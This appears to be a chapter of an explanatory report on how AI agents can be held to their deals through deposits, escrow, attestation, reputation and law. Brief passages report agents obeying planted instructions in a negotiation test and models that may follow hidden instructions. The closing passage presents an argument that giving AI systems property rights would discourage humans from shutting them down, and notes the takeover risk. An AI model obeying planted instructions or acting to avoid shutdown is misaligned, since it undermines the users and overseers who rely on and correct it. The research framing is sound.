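According to Tomašev and colleagues, small misunderstandings like this spread easily because each agent carries out any request that its safety rules don't forbid. They want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. For example, C could have asked whether anyone needed step-free access. Similarly, under AP2, a merchant that isn't sure what the user wants can require her to confirm the purchase.

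Each agent could also pass on Nora's original words, but then every agent would learn about her father's disability. A could instead add "step-free access" to the signed limits, so the box office can check for it without knowing who needs it. This works only if A recognises which details are essential.

Someone can also deliberately hide a task's purpose. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a criminal could split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. An agent that screens only its own part may find nothing to object to.

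### How errors build up

If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Five steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time give

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so the chain fails almost a quarter of the time. For the chain to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99 percent of the time.

The same calculation applies to attacks. In the negotiation test described earlier, the most resistant model obeyed about 5 percent of planted instructions. If five agents each read one such instruction and the risks are independent, at least one agent obeys about 23 percent of the time.

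Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because they tend to find the same things difficult. This can help a simple chain. If five agents each fail on 5 percent of jobs, the chain succeeds 95 percent of the time when they all fail on the same jobs, but only 75 percent of the time when no two fail on the same job. Every other pattern of failure gives a figure between these two.

Shared weaknesses do more harm when one agent checks another. Suppose a worker makes an error in each of five independent steps 5 percent of the time, and a checker reviews each step and corrects every error it finds. If the checker finds 80 percent of the errors, each step fails 1 percent of the time and the chain succeeds about 95 percent of the time. But a checker that is a copy of the worker may overlook the worker's mistakes. If it finds only 20 percent of them, the chain succeeds about 82 percent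 of the time.

Using a different model as the checker may help less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests.

The formula also leaves out failures that arise between steps. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in systems of cooperating agents. Some came from poor design or weak checking of results, and others from misunderstandings between agents, which testing each agent alone would miss.

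### When everyone expects someone else to check

A mistake can pass through a chain even when several agents could catch it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that C has bought tickets for the wrong date, which would cost each agent's owner $50 in lost business. A check costs $2 and always finds the mistake. If nobody else checks, a check saves an owner 0.1 × $50 = $5 on average, so it is worthwhile. But if an agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that another agent will check, its check saves only 0.3 × $5 = $1.50 on average. That is less than the $2 the check costs, so if all three agents reason this way, nobody checks.

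Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to prevent this. At certain points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. If B accepts liability for the tickets, it can't shift responsibility for a mistake to A or C, so it has a stronger reason to check. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom would also make failures easier to trace.

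Adding a human to the chain doesn't solve the problem if that person has no real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such a person may serve only to take the blame. The section on law covers whether Nora is legally responsible for her agents' purchases.

### Signed reports about other agents

A usually can't monitor C directly. It has no contract with C, and B may not want to identify C, since A might then hire C itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose "transitive accountability" for such cases. B checks C's work and signs a report, which might record that the subtask is complete and give it a quality score of 0.87. A then checks B's own work and the signed report. If C's mistake harms A, A holds B responsible, and B can make a claim against C.

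The weak point is that A has to trust B's checking. The signature proves that B issued the report and that nobody has altered it, but B may never have looked at the tickets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify B's methods, but B might still skip a check to save money after being certified.

A could recheck some of the work itself, but this gives B only a weak incentive to check C's work. Suppose B saves $2 by signing a report without checking, C's work is faulty 10 percent of the time, and A rechecks one job in ten. A catches B only when it rechecks a faulty job, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. The penalty therefore has to be at least $2 / 0.01 = $200 to make checking worthwhile for B. That is as much as C was allowed to spend on the tickets, and B might disappear instead of paying it.

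## Enforcement by deposits, software and reputation

In the last example, B might disappear instead of paying a $200 penalty for signing a report without checking it. B can't avoid the penalty if it has already put up the $200 as a deposit, which an agent forfeits if it breaks the deal. Software can hold deposits and pay them out. An agent whose past conduct is on record also has its reputation to lose.

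### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose an agent can gain *g* by breaking a deal, and others detect the breach with probability *d*. A deposit *D* deters the agent if

*d* × *D* ≥ *g*, which means *D* ≥ *g* / *d*

A gain of 40 and a detection rate of 80 percent require a deposit of 40 / 0.8 = 50.

Honest agents sometimes lose their deposits by mistake. If this happens in 2 percent of deals, a deposit of 50 costs an honest agent 0.02 × 50 = 1 per deal, which it will probably add to its price. Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because staying honest no longer fully protects the deposit. If *f* is the rate of mistakes, the deposit has to be at least *g* / (*d* − *f*), or about 51.3 here. Mistakes cost much more when breaches are hard to detect. At a detection rate of 10 percent, the deposit has to be 500, and mistakes cost an honest agent 10 per deal.

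Deposits also tie up money. An agent with 1,000 to spare can have 20 deals open at once if each needs a deposit of 50, but only two if each needs 500, so high deposits favour rich firms. The parties also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. A customer who receives it can gain by making false complaints, but if nobody receives it, a cheated customer gets no compensation.

### Escrow and smart contracts

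In escrow, a third party holds the customer's payment and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. A bank, an online marketplace or a smart contract can hold the payment. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers store and update together, so no single operator can quietly change the program or take the money.

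*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a simple case. One agent pays into a smart contract to have a computation done, the other submits a mathematical proof that it has done it, and the program checks the proof and pays. Most work doesn't come with such a proof, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a procedure that assumes the work is good unless the customer objects. With a price of 100 and a deposit of 50, it could go as follows:

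1. Agent A pays 100 into the smart contract, and agent B pays in its deposit of 50.
2. B does the work and submits the result.
3. A has three days to challenge it. If A does nothing, the program sends B 150, which is its payment plus its deposit.
4. To challenge the result, A has to put up 50 of its own, which discourages false complaints.
5. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. The program pays out according to the ruling, and the loser forfeits its 50.

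Escrow protects the payment but not anything else the worker handles. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks where the customer risks only the fee, such as making slides, from tasks where the agent controls the customer's money before anyone can check its work. If a trading agent with a fee of 20 loses the 10,000 it controls, escrow can return only the 20 to the customer.

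For such tasks, Hua and colleagues propose an underwriter that promises to compensate the customer in return for a premium. The underwriter may also demand collateral from the agent's operator. If 1 percent of these jobs lost the whole 10,000, the underwriter would have to charge at least 100, five times the trading fee. The customer would then know how risky the agent is and might decide not to hire it. The researchers tested this design in a simulation. Some of them work for companies that develop payment systems for agents.

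### What a smart contract can't see or undo

A smart contract can act only on information that reaches the blockchain. It can confirm a payment on the same blockchain, but not that a parcel has arrived. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement whose terms depend on how a building looks. Someone has to report such facts, and the program pays out on a false report just as it would on a true one. Programmers call this the oracle problem, because "oracle" is their term for a source of outside facts.

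The reporter can put up a deposit too, but it has to be large. If a false report can release a payment of 10,000 and others detect 80 percent of false reports, the reporter needs a deposit of 12,500.

The program may also contain mistakes. In one well-known attack, a thief asks a smart contract for a refund and asks again before the program records the first one. In 2016 an attacker used this method to take about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Recovering the money required changing the records of Ethereum, the blockchain that hosted the fund, and users who objected kept the unchanged version running.

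Ordinary mistakes can be just as permanent. A bank can often reverse a transfer to the wrong account, but a smart contract can't reverse a payment unless its developers included a way to do so. They could give someone the power to reverse payments, but everyone using the contract would then have to trust that person.

Blockchains have intermediaries too. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that enforce commitments without one trusted operator. On many blockchains, the block builder, who assembles the next batch of transactions, can see them in advance and choose their order. Suppose agent A has committed to buying a token at any price up to 110, and the current price is 100. The block builder can buy first, push the price up to 110 and then sell to A. The system enforces the commitment as written, but A overpays because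 the block builder could read it. A could avoid this by encrypting its commitment until the order of transactions is fixed.

### Four ways to check the work

Escrow and deposits depend on someone finding out whether the agent did what it promised. Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to do this.

| Method | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct check by the customer** | Code that the customer can test | The customer may lack the skill or access |
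| **Third-party auditor** | Specialised or confidential work | The worker may bribe or secretly control the auditor |
| **Cryptographic proof** | Computations with exact rules | A correct computation can still give a useless result |
| **Agreement among several judges** | Work that needs an opinion | Judges may make the same mistakes |

The Agent Commerce Protocol, from the company Virtuals, already offers agents an escrow system with an auditor. A third agent, called an evaluator, judges the work before the payment is released. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists four ways to corrupt this step. A worker can bribe the evaluator, flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities, secretly own the evaluator, or manipulate the blockchain's queue so that a dishonest evaluator gets the job. The survey suggests choosing evaluators at random and requiring deposits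 from them. By the earlier formula, if a worker offers a bribe of 100 and half of all bribes are detected, an evaluator needs a deposit of at least 200.

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a trustworthy auditor. The worker runs an agreed program and produces a short proof that the output came from it. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation, and the proof can keep the underlying data secret. For example, an agent could prove that it had correctly calculated an average from medical records without showing anyone the records. But a proof that the agreed model produced a translation doesn't establish that the translation reads well.

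These proofs also take a lot of computing. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that proving the output of a small neural network such as GPT-2 took 10 to 20 times as much computing time as running it. Methods may have improved since, but current models are far larger.

Most systems therefore monitor agents and punish those caught cheating. Sun and colleagues warn that this works badly when the gains from cheating are occasionally enormous. A deposit of 50 deters an agent when it stands to gain 40 by cheating, but not when it has a chance to gain 10,000. They cite a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss.

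Several judges can be more reliable than one if their mistakes are independent. If each of three judges is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90 percent of cases. If the judges are identical copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. Paying judges for agreeing with the majority also creates a bad equilibrium. If every judge approves everything without looking, all of them get paid, and none gains by being the only one to do the work.

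### Checking which program is running

An agent usually runs on a machine its owner controls, so the owner could show others one program and run a different one. The trusted execution environments described in the section on auctions can detect this substitution through remote attestation. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone who has read the program can compute its hash and compare it with the signed one.

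Programs that read each other's code need proof that the code they read is the code that will run, and attestation provides it. The parties must also agree to count only actions signed by the attested program. Otherwise, the owner could start a second program on another machine and act through that.

Attestation is practical for language models too. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 percent. With attestation, a customer that has tested a model can confirm that the same model is doing its work. The signature should also cover the model's instructions and tools, because a model that bargains honestly under one set of instructions may lie under another.

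But the hash of a neural network doesn't reveal what the network will do. People can often tell how a short program will behave by reading its code, but a model that passed every test may still follow a planted instruction or act differently in a situation nobody tested. Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the security of the chip's hardware, which researchers have sometimes broken.

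The owner can also turn the machine off. Chan and colleagues point out that this defeats any commitment that exists only inside the agent. If an agent promises to deliver a report on Friday and the owner shuts it down first, attestation can show that the agent would have delivered it, but the customer still has no report. A deposit held elsewhere gives the owner a reason to keep the agent running.

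The same hardware can enforce a promise to delete information. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay once it knows the information. Schlegel and Sun suggest letting the buyer's agent inspect the information inside trusted hardware. If the buyer declines, the hardware deletes everything the agent has learned, so the seller has to trust only the hardware and not the buyer.

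### When future deals deter cheating

An agent that expects to deal with the same partner again has something to lose even if it puts up no deposit. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance δ of another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. The formula from the section on collusion applies here too, with payoffs of 2 for cooperating, 3 for the first defection and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is worthwhile if

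δ ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2

An agent that defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so defecting brings no net gain if the agents can expect at least one more round on average.

Now suppose the partner notices a single defection only with probability *r*, perhaps because a bad result could also be bad luck. The agent still gains 1 by defecting, but it loses 1 in later rounds only if its partner noticed. Cooperating is worthwhile if

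*r* × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 / (1 + *r*)

If the partner notices half of all defections, the chance of another round has to be at least two thirds. If the partner notices one in ten, the chance has to be about 91 percent, which means 10 more rounds on average.

The formula also applies to reputation. If an agent meets a new partner in every round, *r* is the chance that its future partners learn of a defection and punish it. Those partners also have to interpret the agent's record correctly, which seemed difficult for the language models in *CoopEval*.

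Permanent punishment is a strong deterrent, but one misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. If there is a 2 percent chance of a misunderstanding in each round, cooperation lasts 50 rounds on average. A shorter punishment does less damage after a misunderstanding but deters less. If both agents defect for one round after a defection and then cooperate again, the defector gains 1 and later loses at most 1, so the punishment fails to deter defection whenever δ is below 1. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter it if δ is at least 0.62.

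Reputation also doesn't deter cheating in an agent's last deal, because the agent has no future deals to lose. An owner that plans to retire an agent next week could let it break its promises this week. This is a reason to attach the record to the owner instead of the agent.

Reputation can reduce the deposit that an agent needs. In the example with a gain of 40 and a detection rate of 80 percent, suppose a detected breach also costs the agent 30 in future business. The condition becomes 0.8 × (*D* + 30) ≥ 40, so the required deposit falls from 50 to 20. A new agent without a reputation would still need to deposit 50.

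### New identities and padded records

An agent can escape a bad record by opening a new account. If that costs 1 and newcomers earn as much as established agents, a ruined reputation costs the agent 1 instead of 30. A market can prevent this by paying newcomers less. If they earn 3 less on each of their first 10 jobs, starting again costs about 30, but honest newcomers bear the same cost. The credentials in the last section can avoid that cost to newcomers by linking each agent to a verified person or firm.

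Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could also build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose an agent does 99 jobs worth 0.10 each, then takes a job worth 1,000 and disappears with the money. Its record was perfect when the last customer hired it, but no one had trusted it with more than 0.10. The customer should have asked how it had handled jobs of a similar size and kind. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest replacing a single score with signed statements about particular skills, such as translating legal documents.

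A dishonest owner can get around this by being its own customer. It opens two accounts, pays 1,000 from one to the other and writes a positive review. The money never leaves its control, so the review costs only the transaction fees. Rivals can also abuse reviews, for example by hiring a competitor's agent and falsely reporting that it failed.

### A public reputation system in use

ERC-8004 is a standard for public records about AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. One registry lists the agents and another stores reviews of them. Both have been in use since early 2026. The standard also describes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working version of it on the main networks.

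Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as probably coordinated if the first funds in their accounts could be traced to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file that lists a service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
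| **Reviews** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Reviewers flagged as coordinated** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Median cost of a review** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The method may flag some honest reviewers, because accounts funded from the same source can have different owners. A cryptocurrency exchange, for example, funds accounts for many strangers. But the largest groups also reviewed one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

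Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can review it, even without having hired it. Owners can avoid this restriction by opening another account. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of the reviews, depending on the blockchain, came with no evidence of a payment or task.

The scores are also easy to move because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and reviewers can enter almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

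(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

changes the average to any target *t*. An agent with nine ratings of 90 drops to zero after a single rating of −810. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help less than one might expect, because most agents have few reviews. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent would need only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

Some reviewers used the field to enter an agent's revenue in dollars instead of a rating, so a value of 1,600 could be averaged with a score of 80. Under the label "review", some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100.

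The standard's designers warn against averaging every review and expect users or outside services to select trustworthy reviewers. But Xiong and colleagues report that the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. A second study, cited in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), also found many registrations but little real activity.

It isn't clear how much harm the false reviews have done. Xiong and colleagues didn't investigate whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score. In their payment data, the median agent on Base had received only $0.70, so there was often little to steal, although that amount is still 259 times the cost of a review.

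They recommend using a median instead of an average, so that an attacker would need to control about half the reviews. They would also require evidence of a payment or task for each review and limit the influence of accounts funded from the same source. The last rule matters because an owner can easily pay itself.

### Testing deposits for damage by agents

Nobody has yet studied deposits between agents on a comparable scale. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents the closest test, a prototype called Recourse designed to compensate customers for damage that agents cause.

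Suppose an agent is going to work on a customer's database. Its operator first registers what the agent may change, how to restore the data, what counts as evidence and a formula for compensation. In one example, the operator deposits $10,000 and the formula allows up to $1,000 per claim. If the agent deletes too many rows, software first restores a backup. The deposit then pays for the remaining loss unless someone successfully challenges the claim.

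In simulations with artificial faults, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percent compared with a system that only checked permissions and restored backups, partly because it let the agents carry out fewer harmful actions. In the run that Bindschaedler and colleagues break down in full, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Compensation from the deposit accounts for 1,198 units of this reduction, or less than half, and the other 1,332 come from harm that never happened.

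An ordinary escrow service with the same rules did exactly as well. The blockchain is useful only if the customer fears that the escrow service will suppress a complaint or refuse to pay. Two firms that both trust a bank could get the same protection more simply.

Recourse relies on someone to challenge false claims. Suppose a claimant and a challenger each put up 50, the winner takes the loser's 50, and checking a claim costs 5. If the challenger thinks a claim is false with probability *p*, a challenge is worthwhile when

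50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 5 ≥ 0, which means *p* ≥ 0.55

But outsiders don't know which claims to suspect before checking them. If 2 percent of claims are false and a check always reveals them, checking a random claim costs 5 and earns 0.02 × 50 = 1 on average. Outsiders have no reason to check unless at least 10 percent of claims are false. The operator has a stronger reason to check because its own deposit is at stake, but it might be offline or out of business.

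In simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, losses rose to about five times their usual level when claimants overstated what they had lost and nobody challenged them. When challengers colluded, 58 percent of valid claims failed. A deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight failures at once, but not 16.

Recourse was also tested on a real database program, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, all running on one machine. The operator's own software signed all the evidence of what happened. Under Recourse's rules, such evidence is too weak for automatic payment, so these claims would have gone to arbitration. Stronger evidence would have to come from the database or cloud provider, and the prototype can't yet obtain it.

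The researchers ran the smart contracts on a public test network, where mistakes don't cost real money. They estimate that settling an undisputed claim could cost from less than a cent to $278, depending on the network's fees. A dispute would raise the higher figure to $309, nearly a third of the maximum payout of $1,000.

Recourse doesn't cover leaked secrets, irreversible transfers or damage to a firm's reputation. Restoring a backup doesn't undo these harms, and the loss may be far larger than any deposit an operator could afford. Bindschaedler and colleagues would require approval before an agent takes any action that risks them.

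## Enforcement by law

When no deposit covers a loss, the injured party can still go to court. The court can make a firm pay, but it first has to decide which person or firm is responsible. In this section, a contract means an agreement that courts enforce, not the transfer of payoffs discussed earlier.

Suppose Omar, who owns a bakery in Michigan, asks his AI agent to buy 50 trays for his oven. The oven needs trays 60 cm wide, which usually cost $10 each. His agent orders 50 trays from a wholesaler's agent, but they are 40 cm wide and cost $40 each. Omar notices only when they arrive. He has paid $2,000 for trays he can resell for $300, so he has lost $1,700.

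If the order had specified 60 cm, the wholesaler would have broken the contract and would have to compensate Omar. But the listed width was correct, and the wholesaler delivered what Omar's agent ordered.

### Is there a contract, and whom does it bind?

Nobody at either business saw the order before the agents agreed on it, but American law has long allowed contracts to be formed this way. In the 1990s, legal rules written for paper documents were hindering online trade, and the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) gave states a common text for removing these obstacles. Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The act treats such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the order counts as Omar's.

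Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their behaviour. New York has its own law on electronic signatures, and a federal law also recognises contracts made by electronic agents.

For other countries, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. Its text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) explain how to attribute an automated action to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings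 and who benefited. Omar set the task and wanted the trays, so the order would probably be his under this rule too.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL adopted this one in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December, but it isn't clear whether any country has enacted it. UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce has spread to over 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The Commonwealth's model law is meant to make the newer texts easier to adopt.

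### Can Omar undo the deal?

A buyer who misjudges what he is buying is usually still bound by the contract. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats that he believed were old, although the farmer had supplied a sample of new ones. The judges ordered a new trial and held that such a mistake, even if the farmer had noticed it, would not free the trainer unless it concerned the terms of the deal. Omar's agent made a similar mistake when it agreed to buy trays of a stated width and wrongly assumed that they would fit.

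The best-known case on mistakes in automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, so the program lost access to outside prices. Orders on the exchange gradually ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price on offer.

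The trading firm B2C2 made that offer through a program that priced ether at 10 bitcoin when it had too few other prices to go by. The customers paid about 250 times the market price, which was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Most of the judges held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was not a mistake about the terms. Both programs always gave the same output for the same input, so to decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had chosen the price of 10 mainly to keep the program running and to protect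 the firm in unexpected conditions, not to trap mistaken buyers.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have let a court set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong. At $40 a tray, Omar would probably lose under either approach, because some buyers willingly pay four times the usual price for fast delivery. At $2,500 a tray, 250 times the usual price, Mance's approach would probably let him out of the contract. The majority would still want evidence that the wholesaler knew of a mistake or took unfair advantage of one.

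A test based on the programmer's knowledge works badly for language models. No programmer chose the price of $40, and the same conversation might produce a different price next time. The Singapore Court of Appeal limited its reasoning to programs with predictable outputs. If the wholesaler's agent closed the deal after writing in its notes that the buyer had probably confused two sizes, a court could treat the note as the wholesaler's knowledge, or it could consider only what the staff knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts, but left the question to judges.

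An optional rule in the model law prevents the other side from relying on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would help Omar at $2,500 a tray, since any wholesaler should recognise that price as an error, but probably not at $40. The American act has a narrower rule for individuals who make a mistake while dealing with a firm's program and get no chance to correct it. Omar can't easily use this rule, because his agent made the mistake.

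### When the seller's agent is wrong

Omar would have a better case if the wholesaler's agent had said the trays would fit his oven. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a similar false statement. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, but the airline refused the reduction because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

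Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt, the customer, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Other courts don't have to follow this decision, and Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. A court might expect more from a purchasing agent, which could have compared the width in the listing with the width of the oven in an instant.

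### Who bears the loss?

Omar's bank probably won't refund him. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a business payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment. Consumers who give an agent their bank credentials are generally responsible for its transfers, even those that go beyond their instructions. Consumers are better protected when they pay by credit card, because they can dispute charges for goods that they haven't accepted or that didn't arrive as agreed. The merchant then usually bears the loss.

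Omar could instead claim against the company that provided his agent. According to Mondaq, this is the unresolved part of the law. The provider's terms may also limit what he can recover. If he pays $20 a month and the terms cap the provider's liability at one year's fees, he can recover at most $240 and bears at least the other $1,460.

Records of what Omar approved, such as the signed mandates described earlier, would help only partly, because approving a $2,000 budget is not the same as approving every choice an agent makes within it. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a system that records which terms an agent accepted and pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But some retailers, including Target, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

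### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose Omar had told his agent to spend no more than $600. If an employee had ignored this limit, the wholesaler could hold Omar to the order only if Omar had given it reason to believe the employee had authority to place it. Otherwise, the wholesaler could usually sue the employee for pretending to have that authority. An AI agent has no money of its own to pay such a claim.

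If a court instead treats the agent as a tool, a private limit may not matter, because Omar chose to use the tool and the wholesaler never saw the limit. UNCITRAL leaves the ordinary law of agency in place, so a court might take either view. Omar would be safer if his agent showed sellers a signed requirement that the trays be 60 cm wide. A wholesaler that had seen it would find it hard to hold him to an order for 40 cm trays.

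### Several firms, unknown users and foreign courts

An agent's mistake may come from the company that sells the agent, the developer of its model or the owner of a database it consulted. If a database gave the wrong size for Omar's oven, each of these firms can blame another. The model law does not cover disputes between users and the firms that supply their systems.

A recent American case shows how much can depend on how firms build an agent. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for the user. It runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's shop, and sued under a federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site because the user's permission did not override Amazon's ban, according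 to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted this restriction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person". The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* says the result could differ if a provider's own servers contacted the shop or if the agent acted without a specific instruction.

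FindLaw (2026) reports that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, and that Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. The ruling protects providers more clearly than users, because if the user is the one who acts, the user is also the obvious person to sue. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service.

Holding the user responsible doesn't help if nobody can find out who the user is. If an anonymous agent orders trays on credit and never pays, the wholesaler has a valid claim but can't identify whom to sue. The wholesaler could demand payment in advance, but when buyers pay first, an anonymous seller could keep the money and deliver nothing.

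Omar would face further problems if the wholesaler were abroad, say in Singapore. A UN convention on international sales would normally cover the deal, since both countries have joined it, but it leaves the validity of contracts to national law. A court would therefore have to decide which country's rules on mistake apply. The seller's terms often settle this, and Omar's agent may have accepted them without telling him. Even if he won, collecting $1,700 abroad could cost more than he recovered.

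### Strict liability and insurance

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to close these gaps. As of late 2026, most are still only proposals or apply to narrower cases.

| Remedy | What is already law | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | From December 2026, EU rules cover defective software that causes injury, property damage or loss of data | Liability of deployers for any loss their agents cause |
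| **Compulsory insurance** | British insurers must compensate victims when an insured self-driving car causes an accident | Insurance for AI agents in general |
| **Registration** | The EU's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk systems | A public register of all agents |
| **Limited legal capacity** | No country lets an AI system own property or make contracts in its own name | A right for AI systems to do both |

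Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm even if it was not careless. Suppose Omar's provider could cut the share of wrong orders from 3 to 1 percent by spending $10 per order on extra checks. If a wrong order costs $1,700, the checks save an average of 0.02 × $1,700 = $34 per order. But if the provider's liability is capped at $240, they save the provider at most $4.80 per order, so it has no reason to pay for them. Full liability would give it a reason. A rule based on carelessness could too, but Omar would have to prove that leaving out the checks was careless, which could cost more than his loss.

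Full compensation would also give Omar less reason to write clear instructions, and providers would raise their prices to cover his mistakes. Omar is the deployer under the EU's AI Act, which defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system in the course of their work. Under that definition, strict liability for deployers would protect people his agent harmed, but not Omar himself. The new EU rules on defective software wouldn't help him either, because they don't cover a purely financial loss such as an unwanted purchase.

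Liability does little if the responsible firm can't pay. Compulsory insurance would ensure that money was available, and insurers could charge less for safer agents. But insurers would have little past data for setting prices, and many agents may fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1,700. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, or $170,000. If the agents all use one model and fail together, the average yearly loss is the same, but a year in which they fail costs $17 million. A small insurer could go bankrupt and leave many of those claims unpaid.

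### Registration and legal capacity

With a register of agents, an injured party could find out whom to sue. But a dishonest user could copy an agent in seconds and run the copy unregistered. A register is also of little use if nobody checks the entries, as the blockchain registries in the last section show. Registering the firms that provide agents would be easier. According to Mondaq, Visa already requires firms that let agents pay through its network to register, verify users' instructions and keep records. However, this is a private rule and applies only to payments on that network.

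Legal capacity would let AI systems be parties to contracts themselves. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that sufficiently capable AI systems with their own goals should be able to own property, make contracts and sue over harm done to them. They compare the relationship between humans and such systems to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Trade would give both sides something to lose, as in the repeated games in the last section. An AI system that expected many profitable deals would have a reason to keep its promises, and humans would have a reason not to shut it down.

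The argument applies only to AI systems that value what they could earn, and it is unclear whether any current system does. A system powerful enough to take what it wanted might also stop needing trade, and the property it had accumulated could then make it more dangerous.

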